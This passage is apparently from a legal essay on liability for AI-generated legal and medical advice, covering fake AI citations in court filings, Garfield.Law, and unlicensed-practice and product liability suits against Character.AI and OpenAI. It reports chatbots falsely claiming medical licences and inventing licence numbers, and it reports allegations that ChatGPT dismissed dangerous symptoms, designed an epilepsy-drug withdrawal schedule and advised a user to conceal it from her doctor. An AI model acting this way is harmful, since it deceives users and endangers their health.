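This result offers other firms only limited reassurance, because the motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power to impose sanctions, which requires bad faith or something close to it, and a firm that had repeatedly warned its lawyers was unlikely to have shown either. If Rule 11 had applied, as it does to ordinary motions, the firm would have been presumed to share responsibility.

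The policy also had gaps. Practice group leaders could use AI without permission. Until the incident, Butler Snow had not promised a procedure for checking every citation before filing, and the junior lawyers on this team did not check what partners added. A bar authority applying Rule 5.1 could reasonably ask why no such procedure existed in 2023.

English judges have asked for more than a written policy. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers two cases. In one, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five cases that do not exist. The law centre instructing her did not routinely check barristers' citations. When the council's lawyers complained, the law centre sent them a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre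 to pay £2,000 each.

The barrister denied using AI tools for her research. The High Court reasoned that either she had included fake cases deliberately or her denial was untrue, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings partly because of how junior she was and because of unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her.

In the other case, a man suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations they put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading them. The High Court referred this solicitor, the barrister and the law centre's chief executive to their regulators.

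Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, compared relying on AI research to relying on a trainee's work, which a lawyer also has to check. She added that managing partners and heads of chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone complies, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future cases. In her view, regulators' published guidance was not enough on its own. The same criticism would apply to a firm whose main precaution was a warning email.

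Later American decisions have been inconsistent. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Alabama reprimanded a lawyer who had used fake citations while at Gordon Rees, a large firm, but did not sanction the firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). In 2026 a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

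Two orders from late 2026 differ sharply in severity. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third took responsibility for the brief's errors despite having received it at the last minute. That outcome is hard to reconcile with *Johnson*, where the lawyer who drafted the motions also took full responsibility but was still removed from the case.

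A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already imposed case-terminating sanctions, which decide a case against the offending side.

### Counting the cases

Charlotin had identified 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the number was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. The total rose by about five a day, though some of the added cases may be older decisions that took time to find.

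The database covers court decisions, so it does not show how many lawyers have filed false citations. Pierga (2026) points out in *GPT, Esquire* that many entries concern people who represented themselves, to whom Opinion 512 does not apply. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI had made up. The database also omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them, as well as mistakes that never reach a court, such as a badly drafted will. Because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, the rising total does not show whether lawyers who use it are becoming more or less careful.

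### Why the client may recover nothing

Sanctions deter misconduct and sometimes compensate the other side for wasted time. A client who wants compensation has to sue for malpractice and prove the same four elements that a patient must prove. Breach should be easy to prove, since few experts would testify that competent lawyers cite cases without checking that they exist.

Causation is much harder to prove. The client has to show that the original case would probably have gone better with competent work, which lawyers call the "case within a case". In effect, the malpractice court tries the old dispute again as the lawyer should have argued it. If the client was claiming money, she may also need to show that her opponent could have paid.

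Suppose a court struck out a lawyer's brief because of invented citations, and the client lost a claim worth $200,000. If the client would have had a 40 per cent chance of winning with a proper brief, an American court will normally award her nothing, because she would probably have lost anyway. If her chance was 60 per cent, she can recover the full $200,000. English courts generally value the lost chance itself, so she would get about $80,000 in the first situation and $120,000 in the second.

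In *Lacey*, Wilner acknowledged that the client was "clearly not at fault" but would bear the outcome. He denied her the documents because of her lawyers' briefs, so the link between the false citations and the lost motion is unusually clear. But in a malpractice suit, she would have to prove that a brief without them would have won her the documents, and that the documents would have improved her result against the insurer.

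The English claimants would find it even harder. In the housing case, the council had provided the man with accommodation before the costs hearing, so he may have lost nothing. In the bank case, a barrister had advised against making the application, which suggests it would have failed even with real citations.

Lawyers caught citing invented cases often argue that real cases support the same point. Butler Snow argued this in *Johnson*, and Manasco refused to reduce the penalty for what she called "a stroke of pure luck". The same argument could win in a malpractice suit, because accurate citations would have led to the same result. It would fail if the judge had punished the client for the false citations, as Wilner did.

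No court appears to have ruled on a client's malpractice claim over a lawyer's use of AI. Many of the losses are probably too small to justify a second lawsuit, and a firm has good reasons to settle quietly or waive its fees. Butler Snow charged Alabama nothing for the erroneous filings or the investigation that followed, and the state's attorney general still wanted the head of the practice group as counsel. If a claim reaches judgment, the firm's AI policy should matter less than it did in *Johnson*, because a firm is vicariously liable for its lawyers' negligence however good its policies are.

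### Garfield.Law and Arizona's business licences

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. Its software helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 (Global Legal Post, *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*) by guiding them through the small claims process up to trial.

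The SRA examined the firm's procedures before authorising it. The software cannot propose case law, which removes the most obvious way it could produce fictitious cases. It takes each step only after the client has approved that step. The firm must supervise and monitor the system, more closely during the launch phase, and carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every firm. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's output and for anything that goes wrong.

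These terms settle in advance most of the questions that the blood-thinner patient would have to dispute. A Garfield client is dealing with a regulated, insured firm, and a solicitor can face discipline for what the software does. The client does not have to persuade a court that software is a product, or that its advice counts as professional work. But the service is narrow. According to Legal Era, Garfield gives no advice on the merits of a case, so a business that wants to know whether its claim is worth pursuing must ask someone else.

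A solicitor can be accountable for a document without having read it. The SRA described processes for checking quality but did not say that a solicitor would read everything before it went out. Client approval is a weak substitute, because few small businesses could spot a legal mistake in a witness statement.

In June 2026 Garfield won a case at trial for a freelance HR consultant with £7,000 in unpaid fees. It had prepared the witness statements, disclosure documents and trial bundles, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) notes that the other side had a solicitor and a barrister. Robbie's *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (2026) reported that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work. If so, either the firm had relaxed its supervision since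 the launch phase, or it was monitoring the system in general without reading each document. One win in a debt claim is weak evidence of reliability, and figures for errors and complaints across all of the firm's claims would be more useful.

Arizona also licenses law firms as businesses, but it does so to let people who are not lawyers own them. Such a firm, known as an alternative business structure, needs a licence from the state's supreme court and a compliance lawyer responsible for keeping it within the ethics rules. The authorities can discipline the business as well as its lawyers, which most states cannot do.

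An AI company with an Arizona licence would still need licensed people to do or supervise the legal work, because the licence does not allow software to practise law. The SRA went further with Garfield, deciding that a service delivered through software could meet its rules as long as named solicitors were accountable for the results. Neither model covers a company such as OpenAI, which offers a chatbot to the public with no law firm behind it. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that it had practised law without a licence.

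## Can a company's chatbot practise medicine or law without a licence?

Two months after Nippon Life sued OpenAI, Pennsylvania similarly accused Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters, of practising medicine without a licence. Neither court appears to have ruled on the accusation by early December 2026. Both courts have to apply laws that legislators wrote with human impostors in mind.

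### What the state has to prove

A chatbot company has no licence to practise medicine or law. To prove unlicensed practice, the state must also show that the chatbot did something the statute reserves for licence holders, and that this was the company's own act.

Statutes and courts define medical and legal practice very broadly. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, which, read literally, could include advice on healthy cooking. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1933 that practising law includes preparing court papers and, in general, giving clients any advice connected with the law. Because these definitions are so broad, judges have to decide case by case whether ordinary help counts as practice.

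The state can often avoid that problem because pretending to be licensed is also illegal. Pennsylvania's Act separately forbids practising medicine, purporting to practise it, using a title such as "physician" to claim authority to practise, and claiming that authority in any other way. Someone who puts up a "Doctor of Medicine" sign therefore breaks the law even if they never see a patient.

The Act also lets the medical board ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without showing that anyone was hurt, since licensing is meant to prevent harm. In a 1947 case about unlicensed taxis, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reasoned that when the legislature makes conduct unlawful, it has already decided that the conduct injures the public.

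The Act applies to any "person". Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes count corporations as persons unless the context indicates otherwise, so Character Technologies probably can't avoid the Act just by arguing that a company isn't a person.

### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

The Pennsylvania Department of State filed its case on 1 May 2026. Its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

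The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether the character could assess if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too, but the number it gave is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

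The petition makes a single claim, under the Medical Practice Act, and relies mainly on the false credentials. It treats the title of psychiatrist and the invented licence number as unlawful practice in themselves. It seeks only an order to stop, not damages or a fine. The state's Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

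This is sensible pleading, because the court can rule for the state without deciding whether software that discusses depression is practising medicine. But it also limits what the state can win. If the judge orders only that the characters stop falsely claiming to hold licences, Character Technologies could comply and still let them discuss depression and medication.

The company has since entered bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They want any sale of the business to protect users, some of whom confided in characters posing as therapists and doctors. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania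 should be able to continue its case. It may be harder to enforce an order against whoever buys the service. The attorneys general raised a similar concern, that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors.

### Whose words are they?

Character Technologies could argue that it never claimed to be a doctor. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the service, and the state accuses the company of "allowing" one of them to pose as a doctor. The Act forbids unlicensed people from practising or claiming to be licensed, but the provisions cited in the petition do not mention allowing someone else to do either. Section 230, a federal law, also generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

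That defence applies better to Emilie's description than to the chatbot's answers. A user may have typed "Doctor of psychiatry", but the company's own model generated the licence number in a conversation with someone else.

Apps differ in how much the user contributes to a chatbot's claim to be a doctor. After Pennsylvania sued, the news organisation Spotlight PA identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and gave them invented symptoms. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, reported that characters on five services, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The Replika character at first said it couldn't give medical advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna",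 by contrast, was a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers.

A user who tells a chatbot to play a doctor and then asks for its licence has created most of the fiction and is unlikely to be fooled. The company's argument is weaker when someone finds Dr. Jenna or Emilie through a search, because that person had no part in creating the fiction. When a reporter tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under the same conditions, they did not claim to be licensed. The test was not a systematic study, but it suggests that companies can prevent such claims if they want to.

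An older precedent also treated software's output as the company's act. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that, under California law, the business behind a website had practised law without a licence. The website took customers' details, filled in their bankruptcy forms and chose which property they should claim as protected from creditors. The advice was automated but personal, and the business had advertised its legal expertise. A court could distinguish ChatGPT because people use it for many purposes, though that does not make its legal answers any less personal.

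Character Technologies could also rely on its disclaimers. Character.AI has for some time displayed notices telling users to treat what characters say as fiction. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't claiming to be licensed, because the audience knows it is drama, and the company could argue that "You are her patient" is likewise part of the fiction. But television surgeons don't answer questions about a viewer's own symptoms, and when a user asks whether a character is licensed and it replies yes, it contradicts the notice on the point the user asked about. Pennsylvania also doesn't have to prove that anyone believed Emilie, although a judge may consider whether anyone could have.

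### Legal information and legal advice

Lawyers have long distinguished between explaining the law, which anyone may do, and telling a particular person how it applies to them. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he was addressing the public and had no relationship with any particular reader.

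Software made that distinction hard to apply well before chatbots. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that built legal documents from a user's answers, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. A disclaimer can settle the matter in Texas because the legislature chose to give it that effect, but other states don't have to do the same.

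In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the lawyer Eran Kahana draws the line between legal information and legal advice at the point where a system stops comparing information and reaches a legal conclusion tailored to one user's situation. A user who asks "How long do defendants have to answer a debt claim in Illinois?" is requesting information, while one who asks "I got these papers on 3 March, so what should I file?" is requesting advice. A chatbot can move from information to advice within a single conversation, and the user, who supplies the facts, may not notice.

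Pierga applies a Minnesota test from *Togstad v. Vesely*, under which someone becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. By that test, a human who did what Nippon Life accuses ChatGPT of doing would probably have been practising law. The analogy is imperfect because *Togstad* decided when a lawyer owes a duty to a client, not when an unlicensed person has broken the law. Pierga also describes a chatbot that Alaska's court system developed with a technology company for people without lawyers, which could be illegal if every specific answer counted as unlicensed practice.

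### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA, a separate company. Nippon Life paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from 2019 until late 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims over the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

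A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon Life, used ChatGPT to draft the motion to reopen. The judge refused within about three weeks, finding that "second thoughts" were no reason to undo a settlement.

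Nippon Life counts 30 further filings in the old case. Dela Torre had also started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and she added Nippon Life to it in March 2025. The insurer counts nearly 60 motions, demands and similar requests in that lawsuit, including one that relied on a court decision the insurer says does not exist. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and a court order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. The punitive claim is about 33 times the claimed loss. The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards far above nine times the loss are constitutional, and nine times $300,000 would be $2.7 million.

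Nippon Life makes three claims. One is tortious interference, which means deliberately inducing someone to break a contract, in this case the settlement. Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intended the breach. Its own chronology complicates this claim, because Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, four days before she began using ChatGPT for legal help.

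Abuse of process means using court procedures for a purpose they were not designed for, such as harassment. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre did this out of anger and that OpenAI aided her. Kahana thinks these two claims might survive even if the licensing claim fails, because the court can decide them without ruling on whether AI can practise law. But both raise the question of what OpenAI knew. Nippon Life points to the company's monitoring of chats, though scanning chats for abuse may not give anyone at OpenAI actual knowledge of Dela Torre's settlement.

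The remaining claim is unlicensed practice of law. OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the whole case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" and is not a person. The wording closely follows a 1931 Illinois decision, which defined law practice as giving advice or services that require "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". But the Illinois test depends on the knowledge or skill the service requires, not on whether the provider has any, and the statute is meant to stop impostors who know no law.

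OpenAI's better argument is that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it. She chose what to file, her name was on it, and the judge could deal with anything improper, since Rule 11 applies to people without lawyers too. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, replies that the right to represent oneself protects the litigant and not her helpers. A friend who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly be breaking the law. Kalish also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for promoting ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while describing it as a mere word predictor.

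OpenAI also points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. On 29 October 2025, after most of the filings, OpenAI amended its terms to ban the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon Life cites the timing as evidence that OpenAI had known about the practice and tolerated it.

Kalish points out a weakness in how Nippon Life framed the case. Illinois has a 1917 statute that specifically bans corporations from providing legal services, but the insurer sued under an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. The judge could therefore reject the claim without deciding what the 1917 statute means for AI companies. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

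The larger difficulty is that Nippon Life was never ChatGPT's client. When the Illinois Supreme Court enforced the older law in 1841, it was concerned with the "mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", which mainly threaten the people who rely on them, here Dela Torre. She has not sued OpenAI in this case, and she has described ChatGPT in court as "a tool specifically designed to help" people like her. A licensed lawyer who gave her the same bad advice would usually owe Nippon Life no duty of care, so the insurer could not sue the lawyer for malpractice. It is asking OpenAI for compensation that it might not get from a lawyer, except through the rules against abusing the courts.

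The injunction would affect many people outside the case. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers. Some of those filings are as hopeless as Dela Torre's, but others presumably come from people with good claims who could not afford a lawyer.

### How far free speech protects advice

Advice is speech, so a ban on unlicensed advice raises a First Amendment question. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Court held that the law was probably unconstitutional and refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It accepted that states can regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally restricts speech, and gave malpractice law as an example.

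*Upsolve v. James* tested the rules on unlicensed legal practice more directly. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help poor New Yorkers fill in a one-page response to debt collection suits. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that New York probably could not stop them. An appeals court set that decision aside in September 2025. It agreed that the state was restricting speech, but held that the restriction did not depend on the content of the advice. The rules therefore faced only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

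*Chiles v. Salazar*, the Colorado therapy case, came six months later. It offers chatbot companies limited help, because the Court objected to a ban that favoured one viewpoint. A law that forbids all unlicensed legal advice, whatever the advice is, doesn't favour a viewpoint. The same objection would apply if a state let chatbots encourage users to settle lawsuits but not to fight them.

A ban on falsely claiming to hold a licence is much easier to defend than a ban on true and useful answers. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, but the government can still punish lies told to defraud people, and misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. Pennsylvania's petition is therefore fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

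Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it did, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death. Companies may prefer to rely on their users' right to receive information, because that argument doesn't require them to explain who is speaking.

### Laws against posing as a professional

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, extends existing bans on misusing health care titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids these companies from suggesting, in advertisements or in the AI's replies, that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can act against a company even if it has no licence to revoke.

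Emilie would almost certainly break AB 489, but the AI-only version of the blood-thinner clinic might not. If its app made clear that no human was involved and avoided medical titles, it could tell the patient to stop her medicine without breaking that law, however bad the advice. The state would then have to rely on the general ban on unlicensed practice and argue that the message was medical treatment.

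In March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a broader bill, S7263. Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes it as barring chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and letting affected users sue. The bill would also make a company liable for substantive answers that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave them, and telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. The blood-thinner patient could sue under it without first proving that software can practise medicine. A court would still have to distinguish information from advice to decide whether a human who sent the same message would have broken the law. Companies unsure how a court would decide might block harmless answers too, which makes the bill more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than California's law.

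Other states have turned to consumer protection law. At least eight sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* reports that Iowa's complaint cites dangerous medical advice. These states have to prove that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly, but not that ChatGPT practised medicine. A wrong answer is not automatically deceptive or unfair.

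## Can a user harmed by an app's advice sue the company as if it were a professional?

When a state wins an unlicensed practice case, the company usually has to stop what it was doing and may have to pay a penalty. The person who followed the bad advice gets nothing from that case and has to sue separately. In the version of the blood-thinner case where the AI answered on its own, the patient could sue under five main legal theories, and her lawyer would probably plead several.

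| Theory | What the user must prove, besides injury | Main difficulty when the adviser is an app |
|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The company took on a professional's duty, and the advice fell below that profession's standard | No professional formed a relationship with the user |
| Ordinary negligence | The company was careless, for example in testing | There is little agreement on what a careful AI company does |
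| Negligence per se | The company broke a law meant to protect people like the user from this kind of harm | The court must first accept that the company practised medicine |
| Product liability | A defect in the design or the warnings caused the injury | Advice may count as information or a service instead of a product |
| Consumer protection | The company deceived the user or treated them unfairly | Recovery is often limited to a refund |

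### Why "computer malpractice" never caught on

A Florida man suing OpenAI over allegedly bad medical advice from ChatGPT makes eight claims in his complaint, none of them for malpractice. Malpractice seems the natural claim in such a case, and in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, his lawyer argues that a doctor who gave the same advice would be guilty of it.

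American courts have resisted treating computer companies as professionals since at least 1979, when a federal judge in New Jersey decided *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, a dispute over a business computer that never did what the seller had promised. The judge saw no reason to impose a higher duty on computer companies just because their work was complicated and important to their customers. Programmers need no licence and have no board to discipline them. They also disagree about good practice, so an expert witness would struggle to say what the profession expects. In 1986, an Indiana appeals court did hold a programming company to the skill it had claimed to have, but few courts followed.

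Most of those disputes were between businesses over money, and they concerned skill at programming. The blood-thinner patient would instead argue that the company gave medical advice and should meet medicine's standard, whatever the training of the people who built the system. The American Law Institute's second Restatement of torts gives this argument some support. Under it, anyone who undertakes to provide a profession's services must have the skill normal in that profession, so an impostor who treats patients is held to a doctor's standard even if he never went to medical school. The patient would find it hardest to show that the company undertook to provide medical services, which the company will deny if its terms of service state that it doesn't provide them.

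### Is advice a product?

Product liability avoids that problem but raises the question of whether advice is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. The court suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also be a product.

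A chatbot partly resembles both. Like the book, it provides text, but the text addresses one person's situation, and people act on it without working through the reasoning.

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to characters on Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let her product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas or expressions within it. At that early stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. No jury tested them, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, though they can choose to follow it.

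Conway's distinction makes the blood-thinner patient's case harder, because she was hurt by the content of a message. Her lawyer would have to place the defect in the system behind the message, perhaps by arguing that it had no check to keep it from telling people to stop taking essential medicines. That seems a fair description of what went wrong, but almost any bad answer could be described the same way, and a judge might decide that the distinction would then exclude no claims.

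If the claim counts as product liability, the user does not have to prove that the company was careless. One of California's tests for defective design, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), makes her case easier still. She only has to show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help a plaintiff who cannot examine how the model works.

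The damages differ too. California limits what a patient can recover from a health care provider for pain, suffering and similar losses, generally to $470,000 for a non-fatal injury in 2026. An unlicensed chatbot company would have trouble claiming that protection, so an injured user may be better off not suing it as a professional.

Users of legal chatbots are in a worse position because product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are what bad legal advice usually causes. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong filing deadline and she loses a $200,000 claim, she would need to persuade a court that the company owed her a lawyer's duty, or rely on misrepresentation and consumer protection law.

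The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used consumer protection law against one such company, DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of deception, alleging that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled. The final order, issued in early 2025, required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming to match a professional unless it had evidence.

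The FTC didn't have to show that DoNotPay practised law or that any customer lost a case, which is why this route is quick. But a subscriber who did lose a case would get at most a small share of that $193,000. The order forbids only unsupported claims, so a company could still advertise that its system performs as well as a lawyer if tests showed that it did.

### The suits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024 and later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. He alleges that it diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. When he had dizzy spells, it allegedly advised him to stay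 in his recliner and to consider the condition serious only after another 8 to 10 episodes.

Blood clots in both lungs nearly killed a Florida man on 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT had allegedly dismissed tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He says his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause of the clots. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

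The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose in May 2025, allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. They argue that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. They made their accusation two months before the similar suit covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, which repeats a description of that later suit as the first known of its kind. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers another suit, which accuses OpenAI of breaking California law through ChatGPT's advice on treating a man's mental health problems.

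The most recent case, filed on 27 October 2026, is the closest to the blood-thinner example. It concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who took lamotrigine for epilepsy and died in February. After Amazon cut her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. According to 凤凰网's *华人女工程师停用癫痫药后死亡 家属起诉OpenAI称ChatGPT指导减药* (2026), a Chinese news report, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a day-by-day schedule that took her from 400 mg to nothing in about 25 days, without any doctor's approval. They also allege that it advised her not to mention the schedule at a medical appointment in January and supported her decision to refuse a blood test that might have revealed it.

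The medical examiner attributed the daughter's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained a fifth of the therapeutic level of lamotrigine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) stresses that the claim that ChatGPT's schedule caused her death is still only an allegation. OpenAI again replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

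Causation will be in dispute in that case, because this kind of death also happens to people who take their medicine. It kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Suppose experts agreed that stopping lamotrigine so fast multiplies the risk by five. Then four out of five such deaths among people who stopped that fast would not have happened otherwise, and the parents could show that the schedule was more likely than not the cause. If stopping that fast raised the risk by only half, the figure would be one in three, and they would fail. They must also prove that she would not have stopped the drug on her own. Even if they win, a jury can reduce the award for her share of the fault, though it may be reluctant to blame her much. The Chinese report cites a *New York Times* analysis of her chats that found at least 158 messages in which she voiced worries about the reduction.

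As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on liability in any of these suits. Rulings in 12 earlier suits against OpenAI may decide some of the same questions. A San Francisco judge agreed in February to coordinate those suits, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he put them on hold until a trial judge took over. They mostly concern suicide and delusions, not medical advice, but they also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

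### Using the licensing law to prove carelessness

Negligence per se lets a plaintiff use the defendant's violation of a law as proof of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight coordinated suits described in the lawyers' motion rely on some version of it. In California, a court presumes that the defendant was careless if the plaintiff proves that the defendant violated a statute, that the violation caused the injury, that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and that the plaintiff belongs to the group it protects. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

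Winters bases this claim on two California statutes. The first, AB 489, bars AI from posing as a licensed professional. It took effect almost six months after his injury, and his examples mostly show ChatGPT sounding confident and knowledgeable, not claiming to be a doctor. The second, the state's long-standing ban on practising medicine without a licence, is the better choice. In January 2025 the state's attorney general had already advised that California law prohibits AI from practising medicine, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California AG Issues Legal Advisory Regarding Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The advisory doesn't bind a court, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody had thought of applying the ban to software.

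Even if OpenAI did practise medicine, the lack of a licence may not have caused the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), an unlicensed chiropractor treated a woman who then became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because a skilled but unlicensed person might have treated her just as well. She had to show that the treatment itself was negligent. New York later changed this rule for medicine by statute, but the court's reasoning still makes sense, and OpenAI will probably make a similar argument.

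If a judge agrees, Winters will need a doctor to testify that a competent colleague would have sent him to hospital, the same evidence a malpractice plaintiff needs. But the medical standard would apply without Winters having to prove that ChatGPT was his doctor, which was the main obstacle to a malpractice claim.

### What a disclaimer is worth

Companies rely on disclaimers against nearly all of these theories, but a disclaimer that helps against one may do little against another.

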